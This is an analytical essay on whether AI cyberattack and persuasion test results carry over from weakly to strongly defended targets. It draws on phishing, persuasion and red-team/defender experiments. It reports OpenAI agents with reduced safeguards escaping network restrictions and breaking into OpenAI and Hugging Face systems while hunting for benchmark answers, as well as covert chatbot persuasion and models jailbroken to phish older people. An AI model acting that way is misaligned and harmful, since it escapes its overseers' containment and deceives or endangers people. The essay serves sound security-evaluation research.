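The FortiGate intruder's success rate was at least 60% if the intruder tried 1,000 devices, but only about 0.6% if the intruder tried 100,000. The state-sponsored campaign is more informative. If "a handful" means three to six, the group had confirmed success against 10% to 20% of its targets before Anthropic stopped it. This is good evidence that the group did not quickly break into everything it attacked, but it might have broken into more of the targets later.

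### Why attack reports don't contain a success rate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one hardened network in ten has a lapse, such as an old account that nobody closed. An attacker with an AI model breaks into 50% of the networks with a lapse and 1% of the others. Across all hardened networks, the success rate is

$$0.10 \times 50\% + 0.90 \times 1\% = 5.9\%.$$

The rate that the attacker actually achieves depends on which of these networks it tries.

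| Hardened networks that the attacker tries | Share with a lapse | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Those where a scan has revealed a lapse | 100% | 50% |
| A random selection | 10% | 5.9% |
| The most valuable, which have the fewest lapses | 2% | 2% |

The model, the attacker's skill and each network's defences are the same in every row. But an investigator who saw only the first campaign would think hardening barely worked, and one who saw only the last would think it nearly always worked. Recording more about the networks would help only if the records included the lapses, and an organisation that knew about a lapse would probably have fixed it.

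Missing records can distort the rate just as much. Suppose the attacker tries 1,000 hardened networks at random, with 59 successes and 941 failures, a true success rate of 5.9%. If investigators learn about every success but only one failure in twenty, they will see 59 successes and 47 failures, an apparent rate of 56%. A security company might instead log every failure but learn of only half the successes, which would give an apparent rate of about 3%.

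Attackers also decide when to give up, and each retry gives them another chance of getting in. The FortiGate intruder could move on because there were plenty of easier targets, but a spy who wants one ministry's files can't switch to another victim. The FortiGate intruder's failures are therefore weak evidence about how a persistent attacker would fare, even one with the same skill and AI services.

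More cases wouldn't solve the problem if they reached investigators in the same way. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. They included only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to classify. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed and that their risk scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

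Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for its September 2026 report. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that the report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. Such figures would show whether a case was one of a hundred or one of a hundred thousand, though even a full count of banned accounts would omit attackers whom Anthropic had not noticed or who used other companies' models.

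The attackers in the reports may also have used a different model from the one an evaluator is worried about. None of the cyber cases in that report involved Anthropic's more capable Mythos or Fable models. A low success rate among these attackers would therefore be little reassurance to a company worried about an attacker with an unrestricted model as strong as those that beat Zero Energy.

### What one confirmed case can establish

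One confirmed success is enough to show that an attack is possible, however the attacker picked the target. The 2025 espionage campaign showed that attackers could use Claude to get into major technology companies and government agencies. AISI's search of its own platform showed that a model could cross internal boundaries in a carefully built and defended cloud system.

Heldt and colleagues describe another case, in which nobody had ordered an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards were looking for the answers to a benchmark. They used previously unknown flaws to get around network restrictions, then broke into OpenAI's research systems and servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Even without a success rate, testers can learn from this case that their own containment can fail.

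Live evidence can also show which defences stopped a particular attacker. The FortiGate intruder's notes cover one person's attempts on many real networks, and they repeatedly give patching and closed ports as reasons for failure. But AWS reports that this intruder couldn't build custom exploits or adapt when a standard method failed, so patching may do much less against a model that can find new flaws and write its own tools. The notes also probably understate the value of defences that made the intruder skip a target altogether, since someone looking for easy logins has no reason to write about devices without them.

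Finally, tests on live systems reveal differences that the designers of a test network might not think to include. On the university network, the professionals together found 49 distinct flaws, most of which were each found by only one or two people. A large real network may therefore offer many unrelated ways in, so a model that fails on a small test network with a single route could still succeed on a real one.

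Some of the differences affected people and AI agents in opposite ways. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw reachable through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS missed it because it worked through text commands, and found it only when Lin and colleagues gave it hints. Another target was an old server with encryption so outdated that modern browsers couldn't open its page. This stopped every professional, but ARTEMIS broke in. Ranking the targets by how hard they were for people would have put these two in the wrong order for ARTEMIS.

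The same network shows why an inventory of defences should come from inspecting machines instead of reading policies. An evaluator going by the university's written rules might well have put the network in the "patched" group, despite the critical flaws the professionals found. If many organisations that count as hardened are in a similar state, a transport formula that uses their written policies will underestimate the danger, even if all its success rates are correct.

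## Do results carry over when the targets are people?

The university's patching rules were a poor guide to the state of its machines. A rule that all staff must complete security training can be just as poor a guide to how many of them an attacker could fool. Organisations mostly use training to defend against phishing, in which a message tricks someone into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Possible defences against persuasion include warnings and people's existing convictions. Researchers can directly measure how much training and warnings help by assigning them at random.

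### How much training helps

UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system, requires yearly security training and also sends its staff imitation phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of these exercises, involving 19,789 employees. The hospital system randomly divided the staff into five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link in an email immediately saw a training page, which differed by group. In the fifth, the comparison group, people who clicked saw only an error message. Each of the ten emails went to people in all five groups, so the training groups and the comparison group received equally difficult emails.

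On average, the click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups. The choice of email affected it far more, as these four examples show.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training page | Clicked, training page (average of four groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Email password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login problem | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

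Training cut clicks on the login email by two thirds but barely changed them on the holiday email. An evaluator who measured the effect on one email and expected the same absolute or proportional drop in clicks on the other would have been badly wrong.

The table also shows why such a study needs a comparison group. If the untrained staff had received the holiday email first and the password email last, their click rate would have fallen from 31% to under 2%. Ho and colleagues suggest that mistaking this kind of drop for an effect of training may explain some of the more favourable results in earlier research.

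The 1.7 points measure a training programme's effect on a whole workforce, which may be much smaller than the effect of good training on someone who pays attention. Only people who clicked saw the training, over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fail later exercises, though they may have been more careful to begin with. The comparison group had some training too, because everyone had to take the yearly course, but Ho and colleagues found no link between how recently people had taken that course and whether they clicked.

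Training might even help the attacker. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a trial at another large organisation, where a random half of the staff saw a training page after clicking on a phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more, compared with 647 in the other half. This contradicts monotonicity, so an evaluator can't treat the click rate of untrained people as a strict ceiling on the rate for trained people.

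### Messages written by AI

The hospital system took its emails from a security company's library of templates. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written emails on 101 people recruited through flyers and mailing lists at universities. The researchers told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails, then randomly divided them into four groups. Of those who received an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system wrote after looking up each recipient online, and 56% when a person could correct the AI's work.

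Heiding and colleagues did not compare trained and untrained people, so this experiment provides no information about how the two differ. They also did not hold the message constant. The experts wrote one email about research jobs for their whole group, while the AI system wrote a separate email for each person. That is reasonable for comparing ways of producing messages, but the groups had only about 25 people each. A 54% click rate in a group that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters, so AI could be considerably better or worse than the experts. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), reports that only 60 of the volunteers clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so some of the others may never have seen the email.

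In later work with older people, the click rate was about a fifth of the rate among people at universities. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on at least one. The difference can't be attributed to age alone, because the older volunteers received emails from shared templates instead of messages based on research into each person. The templates also differed in strength. Four of the nine emails drew no clicks, according to *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, a Reuters report on the same experiment.

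*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which about 7,700 people were sent emails as part of a university's own phishing awareness training. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails personalised by AI and 24.2% for emails personalised by people. As in Heiding's experiment, personalised emails did much better than generic ones. But the click rate for AI-personalised emails was less than a fifth of the 54% among Heiding's volunteers, and this time AI did much worse than people. Czybik and colleagues deliberately used only freely available models and started with only an email address, whereas Heiding's volunteers had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field.

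| Experiment | Recipients | Compared training with no training? | Same messages for the groups compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 university volunteers | No | No |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older volunteers | No | No |
| Czybik and colleagues | About 7,700 university email users | No | No |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 hospital staff | Yes | Yes |

None of these experiments sent the same personalised AI messages to both trained and untrained people. Based on Ho's results, ordinary workplace training would probably help only a little, but emails vary too much to say how much it would reduce a click rate of 54%.

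### Persuasion and prior conviction

Persuasion experiments usually measure a change of opinion instead of a click. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a policy proposal, discussed it with a person or an AI without knowing which, and then rated it again. On a 100-point scale, AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

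Disagreeing with the proposal beforehand only partly protected participants from persuasion. Among initial opponents, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people. AI's advantage over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew relatively much about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

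The format of the conversation mattered more. The AI replied almost instantly and wrote about five times as many words per message as the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. So the AI's advantage may not carry over to a phone call or a doorstep conversation, even with the same people.

A warning can also work as a defence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, in which some participants were told that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. This brief warning roughly halved the change in beliefs. The hospital system's training pages had a much smaller effect, but people in a paid experiment have more reason to read a warning than busy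 employees have to read a training page. Ho and colleagues point out that phishing training also looked more effective in laboratory studies, where volunteers sometimes spent 15 minutes on it. An evaluator who measures a defence on volunteers could therefore underestimate the danger to people who are given the same defence outside a study.

### The same people in a different setting

In Hackenburg's experiments, every participant had agreed to a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. The researchers built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided the participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal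 basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, while one open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The 1-point estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, a roughly tenfold difference.

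The groups were random samples of the same participants, so a difference in population can't explain this gap. Velez and colleagues also reported the effects separately for people who had supported the policy and people who had opposed it, so we can compare changing the setting with changing the people.

| Participants | Covert argument, eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.034 | 0.36 |
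| Previously supported the policy | 0.022 | 0.42 |
| Previously opposed the policy | 0.057 | 0.22 |

(Effects are in standard deviations, towards the side the chatbot argued for.)

Within each setting, one group moved two to three times as much as the other. The setting made a bigger difference, with open conversation moving opponents about 4 times as much as covert persuasion did, and supporters about 19 times as much. Supporters were easier to move than opponents in open conversation and apparently harder to move covertly, but the covert figures are too imprecise to put much weight on that reversal. An evaluator who had tested only open conversations would have greatly overestimated the effect of covert persuasion, even after carefully reweighting the results for people's prior views.

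Psychology replication projects found that moving from a laboratory to the internet made little difference to results, but participants saw the experimental material in both settings. In the study by Velez and colleagues, 40% of the people with the modified chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income, even though the researchers chose a topic that would come up easily and later added features to encourage discussion of the economy. On a selection diagram, this difference between the studies belongs at exposure, a step between the chatbot's instructions and the user's opinion.

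Low exposure explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who encountered an argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the covert effect by that share gives an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who encountered the argument because of the instructions. Low exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two, leaving a factor of about five. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation naming the policy, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, when it was probably strongest.

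The experiment changed more than the setting, since a passing remark and a sustained argument are different treatments. But the setting limits which treatment is possible. A company that wants its chatbot's persuasion to go unnoticed can't have it argue at length about a subject the user didn't raise.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, which seems right for chatbots that covertly steer their users. They expect even smaller effects on issues where people have firmer opinions, which is another argument from easy targets to hard ones. This argument has the usual weakness that better elicitation might have produced a larger effect, since they kept the instructions restrained and did not train the model to be more persuasive. Their result is also less relevant to campaigns or fraudsters who contact people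 openly, because these persuaders don't have to hide the subject of the conversation, though they still have to get people to reply.

### Volunteers, opinions and actions

Volunteers who know they are in a study may behave differently from other people, and it isn't always clear whether this makes the results too high or too low. Heiding and Lermen think their older volunteers may have been unusually cautious, because they knew the study was about emails and received several within a few days. University volunteers, though, might be more willing than usual to open an unexpected email about a research project. In persuasion experiments, payment keeps people in conversations they might otherwise leave. Hackenburg's conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. The hospital staff were in a more natural position, because they knew that exercises took place but not when.

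Stated opinions also may not predict behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But across their experiments, AI's effects on attitudes showed no correlation with its effects on behaviour. Giving people information changed their attitudes, but there was no evidence that it drove the changes in behaviour. An evaluator who used opinion shifts to identify the most dangerous model could therefore pick the wrong one. The 21 points in the basic income experiment are also stated support, which Velez and colleagues converted into hypothetical votes.

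Some experiments measure actions directly. In the study of expert persuaders, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to an AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, while talking to a professional canvasser raised them by 6.6%. This is much better evidence about behaviour than a rating scale, but giving away pennies from a bonus is easier than giving away savings. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect on donations. AI's effect on opinions also fell, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

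Ho and colleagues note that staff who click on a link might still refuse to enter a password or run an attachment. Click rates therefore overstate how many people would give an attacker access, by an amount these experiments did not measure.

### When one deceived person is enough

An attacker who wants to enter an organisation may need to fool only one of its staff. If each of $n$ recipients independently has a probability $p$ of falling for a message, the chance of at least one success is

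$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each of 100 recipients has an independent 2% chance of being fooled, the chance that at least one is fooled is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. A model that fooled only 2% of people in a test would therefore probably fool someone at a company of 100, even though the test result might look harmless.

| Chance that each person falls for it | 10 recipients | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients |
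|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Cutting each person's risk from 2% to 1% still leaves the company of 100 with a 63% chance of at least one success. To lower that chance to 10%, the company would need to cut each person's risk to about 0.1%. Training of the kind Ho and colleagues studied falls far short of this. If it reduced the click rate from 10% to 8.3%, the chance that at least one of 100 people clicked would remain above 99.9%. Retraining a few gullible employees wouldn't be enough either, because 56% of the hospital staff clicked at least once during the eight months.

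The calculation assumes that recipients respond independently, which is doubtful when they all get the same email. Suppose half of an attacker's emails fool nobody and the other half fool 4% of recipients. The average is still 2%, but a randomly chosen email sent to 100 people has only about a 49% chance of fooling at least one of them. Writing a different message for each person makes the outcomes more independent and brings the chance back towards 87%. AI makes this cheap, as Czybik and colleagues spent about $0.03 per personalised email.

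Technical protections can help an organisation more than training its staff. If these protections stopped 19 out of 20 deceived people from giving the attacker access, the risk for each person would fall from 2% to 0.1%, and the risk for the company of 100 would fall from 87% to about 10%. Ho and colleagues recommend hardware login keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. To judge how easily an attacker could enter an organisation, an evaluator therefore needs to know about its login systems as well as its training.

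The formula doesn't apply in the same way to political persuasion, where success usually depends on how many people change their minds. In a company of 100, a message that changes 2% of votes changes about two, and a 1-point shift across an electorate matters only if the result is close.

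## What changes when defenders respond?

The methods described so far treat each attack as a separate event against a target that doesn't react. They rely on three assumptions:

- An attack on one target doesn't affect what happens at the others.
- The tested population and the population of interest share a causal graph.
- The mechanisms that an evaluator carries over from the test still work the same way when somebody uses the result.

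Security teams can break all three, because they warn each other, change their systems during an attack and improve their defences afterwards.

### When one attack affects the next

Statisticians call the first assumption "no interference". It lets us write the outcome at target $i$ as $Y_i(x_i)$, which depends only on what the attacker does at that target. With interference, the outcome is $Y_i(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and the success rate depends on how many other targets the attacker has already tried.

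Suppose an attacker tries hardened networks one after another (the numbers here are invented). Method A works on 40% of networks that have had no warning, but each attack has a 10% chance of triggering a warning that lets all the remaining networks block the method. Method B works only 5% of the time at first, but its first success reveals a flaw in a common product, and after that the method works 80% of the time.

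| Networks attacked | Average success rate, method A | Average success rate, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 20% |
| 100 | 4% | 65% |

In a campaign against 100 networks, method B breaks into about 65 and method A into about four. But a tester who starts every run on a fresh, isolated network would rate method A eight times as effective as method B.

A study by the American research organisation RAND includes a real case of one attacker building on another's work. The study followed a trial described in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. That trial randomly gave half of its 157 participants access to AI tools and asked everyone to complete three attacks from start to finish. AI access mostly made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without it.

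In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running newer models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when processes stalled. In the earlier trial, even technically skilled people had struggled with the harder challenges after eight hours with a 2025 chatbot.

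The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now carry out these attacks. No novices took part in the re-test, so this is an inference, but it seems a fairly safe one for these challenges. The study can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of replacing a chatbot with an agent that acts by itself.

During the re-test, one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left behind on a target. Its time and cost therefore understate what it would have needed on an untouched system. Sperisen and colleagues warn that AI agents could exploit real systems in the same way if an organisation had only partly cleaned up after an earlier break-in. Testers should restore the target after every run if they want to measure a single attack. For a campaign, they should leave the traces in place and let the attackers keep their notes.

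An evaluator can also treat a group of linked targets, such as all the hospitals that share a security provider, as one unit and measure the success of a whole campaign against the group. This works if warnings and stolen information rarely pass between groups. The drawback is a much smaller sample, since sixty hospitals in five groups give only five independent results.

### Dividing an attack into time steps

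The earlier diagram for an attack allowed only one early chance of detection, which is reasonable for a network without a response team, such as Zero Energy. When a team is on duty, staff respond to an alarm by changing the configuration, which affects what the attacker does next and whether another alarm goes off. A diagram with one node per variable would need a loop to show this, and these diagrams don't allow loops.

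The solution is to give each variable a separate copy for each time step. At step $t$, let $a_t$ be the attacker's action, $w_t$ whether it sets off an alarm, $r_t$ the defenders' response and $z_t$ the state of the target afterwards, including the attacker's access. Let $h_{t-1}$ be everything that happened before that step. Arrows now run only forwards in time, and the success rate is

$$
P^{*}(y \mid do(x)) = \sum P^{*}(z_0) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, x)\, P^{*}(w_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)\, P^{*}(r_t \mid h_{t-1}, w_t)\, P(z_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t, r_t),
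$$

where the sum covers every sequence of events that ends in a compromise. The asterisks mark the parts that have to come from the population of interest. As before, the tester also has to record anything that affects several parts at once, such as the quality of the security team.

| Part of the formula | What to measure | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| $z_0$ | Configuration before the attack | Inventory of the population of interest |
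| $a_t$ | What the model does, given what has happened so far | Tests against defenders who respond |
| $w_t$ | Whether and when an alarm goes off | Exercises in the population of interest |
| $r_t$ | Whether and when staff act, and what they change | Exercises in the population of interest |
| $z_t$ | What access the attacker has after each response | Tests on systems with the same technology |

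Tests on undefended networks can't fill in the second row. If a model never loses access during a test, the test doesn't overlap with cases where it does, so it can't show whether the model would then give up, wait or try something noisier.

Testers also need data on alarms. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) told researchers that a model's ability to avoid detection by monitoring was probably the first thing he would want to check.

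Speed also matters much more when defenders respond. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, but their median times were 42.6 and 15.4 hours. Suppose a response team had a 5% chance of stopping the intruder in each hour. An attack that needed 42.6 hours would succeed about 11% of the time, and one that needed 15.4 hours about 45% of the time. Two models with perfect scores on an undefended network could therefore have success rates that differ fourfold on a defended one. This assumes that both models are equally easy to notice in any given hour, but a faster model might well set off more alarms.

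### Experiments with active defenders

The most direct evidence comes from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which tested an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders. In the results below, Claude Opus 4.6 was both attacker and defender. The first two networks were small research ranges with flags to capture, and the other two were professional training exercises.

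| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defenders covering the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 flags | No flags |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 flags | No flags |
| Company exercise | 11 of 13 machines | Not tested | 6 of 13 machines |
| Military exercise | 16 machines | Not tested | No machines |

The drop to zero is less decisive than it looks because, on the 30-machine network, the defenders achieved it by blocking connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. A real company could not operate like that for long, and the experiment did not score whether services kept working.

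In an earlier experiment, described in *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 15-minute matches in which two AI teams, both using Claude Sonnet 4, attacked each other's machines while defending their own. Defenders fixed at least one flaw in 54.3% of the 46 team entries. The figure fell to 23.9% when success also required the service to stay fully available, and to 15.2% when it required that no attacker got in.

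Attackers got in 28.3% of the time, which was not significantly different from either of the stricter defence figures. Balassone and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that AI inherently favours attackers. But fixing a flaw and breaking in are different tasks, so similar rates don't show that the two sides are evenly matched. Every machine had a defender, so we can't tell from these matches how much defending reduced the attackers' success.

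In the military exercise, the difference between 16 machines taken without a defender and none with one may be partly due to time. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over five sessions to take all 16, and it took only three in its first session, which lasted just over four hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ended the defended run after just under seven hours because the attacker had stopped making progress. The defender clearly helped, since it detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later, but the comparison overstates how much.

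The company exercise shows why testers need to measure detection and response separately. When defending, Opus 4.6 took about two hours to detect the attacker, and a smaller model took about 20 minutes. Yet against the smaller model, the attacker captured 11 machines in about the same time as with no defender. The smaller model had left the original passwords in place, and after four hours it accidentally locked itself out. Opus 4.6 changed the passwords, which tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of machines captured to six.

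Even that response created a new weakness. The monitoring system recorded the commands that changed the passwords. The attacker got in with a default login the defender had overlooked and read a new password in those records. On the time-step diagram, the response affected the attacker's next action by removing access and also by giving the attacker information. An evaluator who assumes responses can only hinder an attacker would miss the second effect.

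The six-machine network also gives an example of interference between machines. When the defender protected one of two identical web servers, the attacker switched to the other. A tester who looked only at the protected server would have concluded the defence worked perfectly, even though the attacker still captured four of the six flags.

In the professional exercises, each defending model was run only once on each network, with a 30-minute head start on the attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told the attacker to be stealthy, but it was noisy anyway, so they think their results probably overestimate how well defenders would detect a stealthier attacker. The results are good evidence that active defence can greatly change the outcome, but a poor basis for estimating a general success rate.

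*AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (The Star, 2026) describes an American student competition in April 2026 in which ten teams of eight students and one team of up to 32 Anthropic AI agents defended networks against seven security professionals, some of whom also used AI agents. The AI team came seventh of the eleven. Two of the professionals concentrated on the AI team while the others attacked the students, so the ranking may partly reflect which attackers each team faced.

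While its operator was at lunch, one of the attackers' agents noticed newly installed software, found its default password, broke in and shared the password with the other agents. Because agents can share what they find, evaluators can't calculate a team's chance of success by treating each agent's attempts as independent.

Weaker models may struggle against defenders that adapt. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) tested language models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters in a simulation with five automated defenders and found that the models had trouble sustaining long attacks. This is weak evidence about the best models, which are much more capable.

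### How long a result stays valid

Even a test with realistic defenders describes only the models and defences of its time. AISI measures progress by how long the cyber tasks that models can complete would take a human. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

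If that trend continued, a conclusion that a model was too weak would expire after

$$
T = D \log_2 m,
$$

where $D$ is the doubling time and $m$ is how many times longer the dangerous task is than the longest task the model can reliably complete. For example, if the best model can handle two-hour tasks and the danger starts at 16 hours, $m$ is 8 and it takes three doublings to close the gap. That is about 14 months with the newer estimate and 24 months with the older one.

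Both figures might be too long, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and human experts had timed few of them. The doubling time is fairly robust, since leaving out any one earlier model gives 4.1 to 5.0 months, and the research group METR's results for software tasks imply 4.2 months. But AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast. The tasks also lacked defenders, so the trend may not hold for attacks on defended networks.

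The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the latest models continue a long-term trend instead of marking a sudden jump. It cites researchers who predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year, and they were roughly right. This is some evidence that progress is predictable, but an acceleration would be hard to see near the top of the benchmark because scores can't exceed 100%. AISI's longest tasks have the same limitation.

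Some conclusions have quickly become outdated. The International AI Safety Report 2026 stated that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reliably taken over Zero Energy on its own. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the NCSC now considers cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

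If a model failed against a network, a better model might make that result out of date, but better defences won't. The reverse is true of a success, which a patch or a new response team might make out of date. For old software that nobody updates, a success can therefore remain valid for years, while a failure may be out of date within months.

A conclusion that depends on restricting access to a model also holds only for a limited time, because open-weight models catch up. AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind on cyber tests through most of 2025, but that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were only four to seven months behind. An evaluator who considers a network safe because criminals can't get the best model should therefore say how long that is likely to remain true.

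### Will AI help defenders more than attackers?

Optimists expect defenders to gain more than attackers, because defenders can use the same models, already know their own systems, and can search for flaws before an attacker does. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that AI systems in a two-year competition found and fixed real flaws in open-source software. The systems' developers made them available for anyone to use. AISI's search of its own cloud platform also led to several fixes within two weeks.

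AI may also speed up recovery after a break-in. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) describes a system of small AI models that tries out responses on a copy of the network. On a test network with 33 components, its recovery success rate was 18 to 31 percentage points higher than those of leading general-purpose models. A defence can therefore improve considerably without a better underlying model, though the test covered only three attack scenarios.

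Other defensive tasks are still difficult for AI. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested whether models could find attacks in raw Windows event logs. Opus 4.6 did best, finding 4.49% of the flags, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. Some models stopped searching early because they treated the task as finished. Weak elicitation may partly explain the low scores, since better supporting software could help a defending model as much as an attacking one. Still, Opus 4.6 also took over 11 of 13 machines in the company exercise, so a model that is good at attacking a network may still be poor at noticing an attack.

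The pessimistic view depends less on what AI can do than on how slowly organisations change. Balassone and colleagues summarise, but dispute, the argument that an attacker needs only one working exploit and can keep retrying, while a defender has to fix every flaw without interrupting the service. Hospitals, for example, take a long time to install fixes. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that their matches could not test the effect of such delays, because both sides started work on the same machines at the same moment.

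A fix that AI writes in ten minutes doesn't protect an organisation until somebody installs it, and in the meantime an attacker can use AI to study the fix and work out the flaw. The NCSC's advice suggests that this delay matters more now. KBY Technologies reports that the agency wants organisations to patch within hours.

The evidence for the optimistic view mostly concerns what defenders can achieve when they use AI well, while the evidence for the pessimistic view concerns how many will do so. Both views could therefore be right about different organisations. Suppose that 70% of organisations adopt AI defences quickly and attackers' success rate against them falls from 20% to 5%, while the rate against the slow 30% rises from 50% to 80%. The average success rate only falls from 29% to 27.5%, but the slow organisations are now sixteen times as easy to break into as the fast ones, up from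 two and a half times. An evaluator applying an old result to a particular organisation therefore needs to know how quickly it installs fixes, as well as which defences it had on the day of the test.

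## Which extra data would justify the transfer?

An evaluator with results from soft targets can usually collect some more data, but not enough for a full evaluation of the hardened targets. Selection diagrams help the evaluator choose which data to collect, because each kind of difference between two populations requires its own kind of data.

### From the claim to the data

A workable procedure has five steps:

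1. State the claim, including the model, its budget and tools, its starting position, the population of interest, what counts as success, and the success rate at which somebody would act differently.
2. Draw the selection diagram with people who know how the organisations' security teams work.
3. Locate the differences by adding selection nodes, and write down a reason for every variable that doesn't get one.
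4. Choose the cheapest data that would deal with each difference.
5. Write down a prediction with an interval, then test it on networks from the population of interest.

How much data the later steps need depends on the claim. One success is enough to show that a model can take over at least one hospital's network. Showing that it would take over fewer than 10% of hospital networks requires accounting for every difference between the tested targets and those networks that could raise the rate.

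| How the populations differ | Where it appears in the diagram | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of targets | Node at configuration, $z$ | A survey of configurations in the population of interest |
| Defenders notice more or fewer attacks | Node at detection, $w$ | Detection rates measured in the population of interest |
| Nobody has tested one kind of target | No node, but overlap fails | A test on targets of that kind |
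| The same attack, equally well detected, turns out differently | Node at compromise, $y$ | Outcomes from the population of interest |
| Something unmeasured affects both detection and outcome | Hidden common cause of $w$ and $y$ | A measure of it in the tests and in the population of interest |
| The attacker has better tools or no safeguards | A different treatment, $x$ | New tests with those tools or without the safeguards |

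A survey requires no attacks, and testers can stop a detection exercise before it does damage. They can often test a missing kind of target in a laboratory. The data for a node at $y$ are the hardest to collect, because somebody has to let attacks run to the end in the population of interest.

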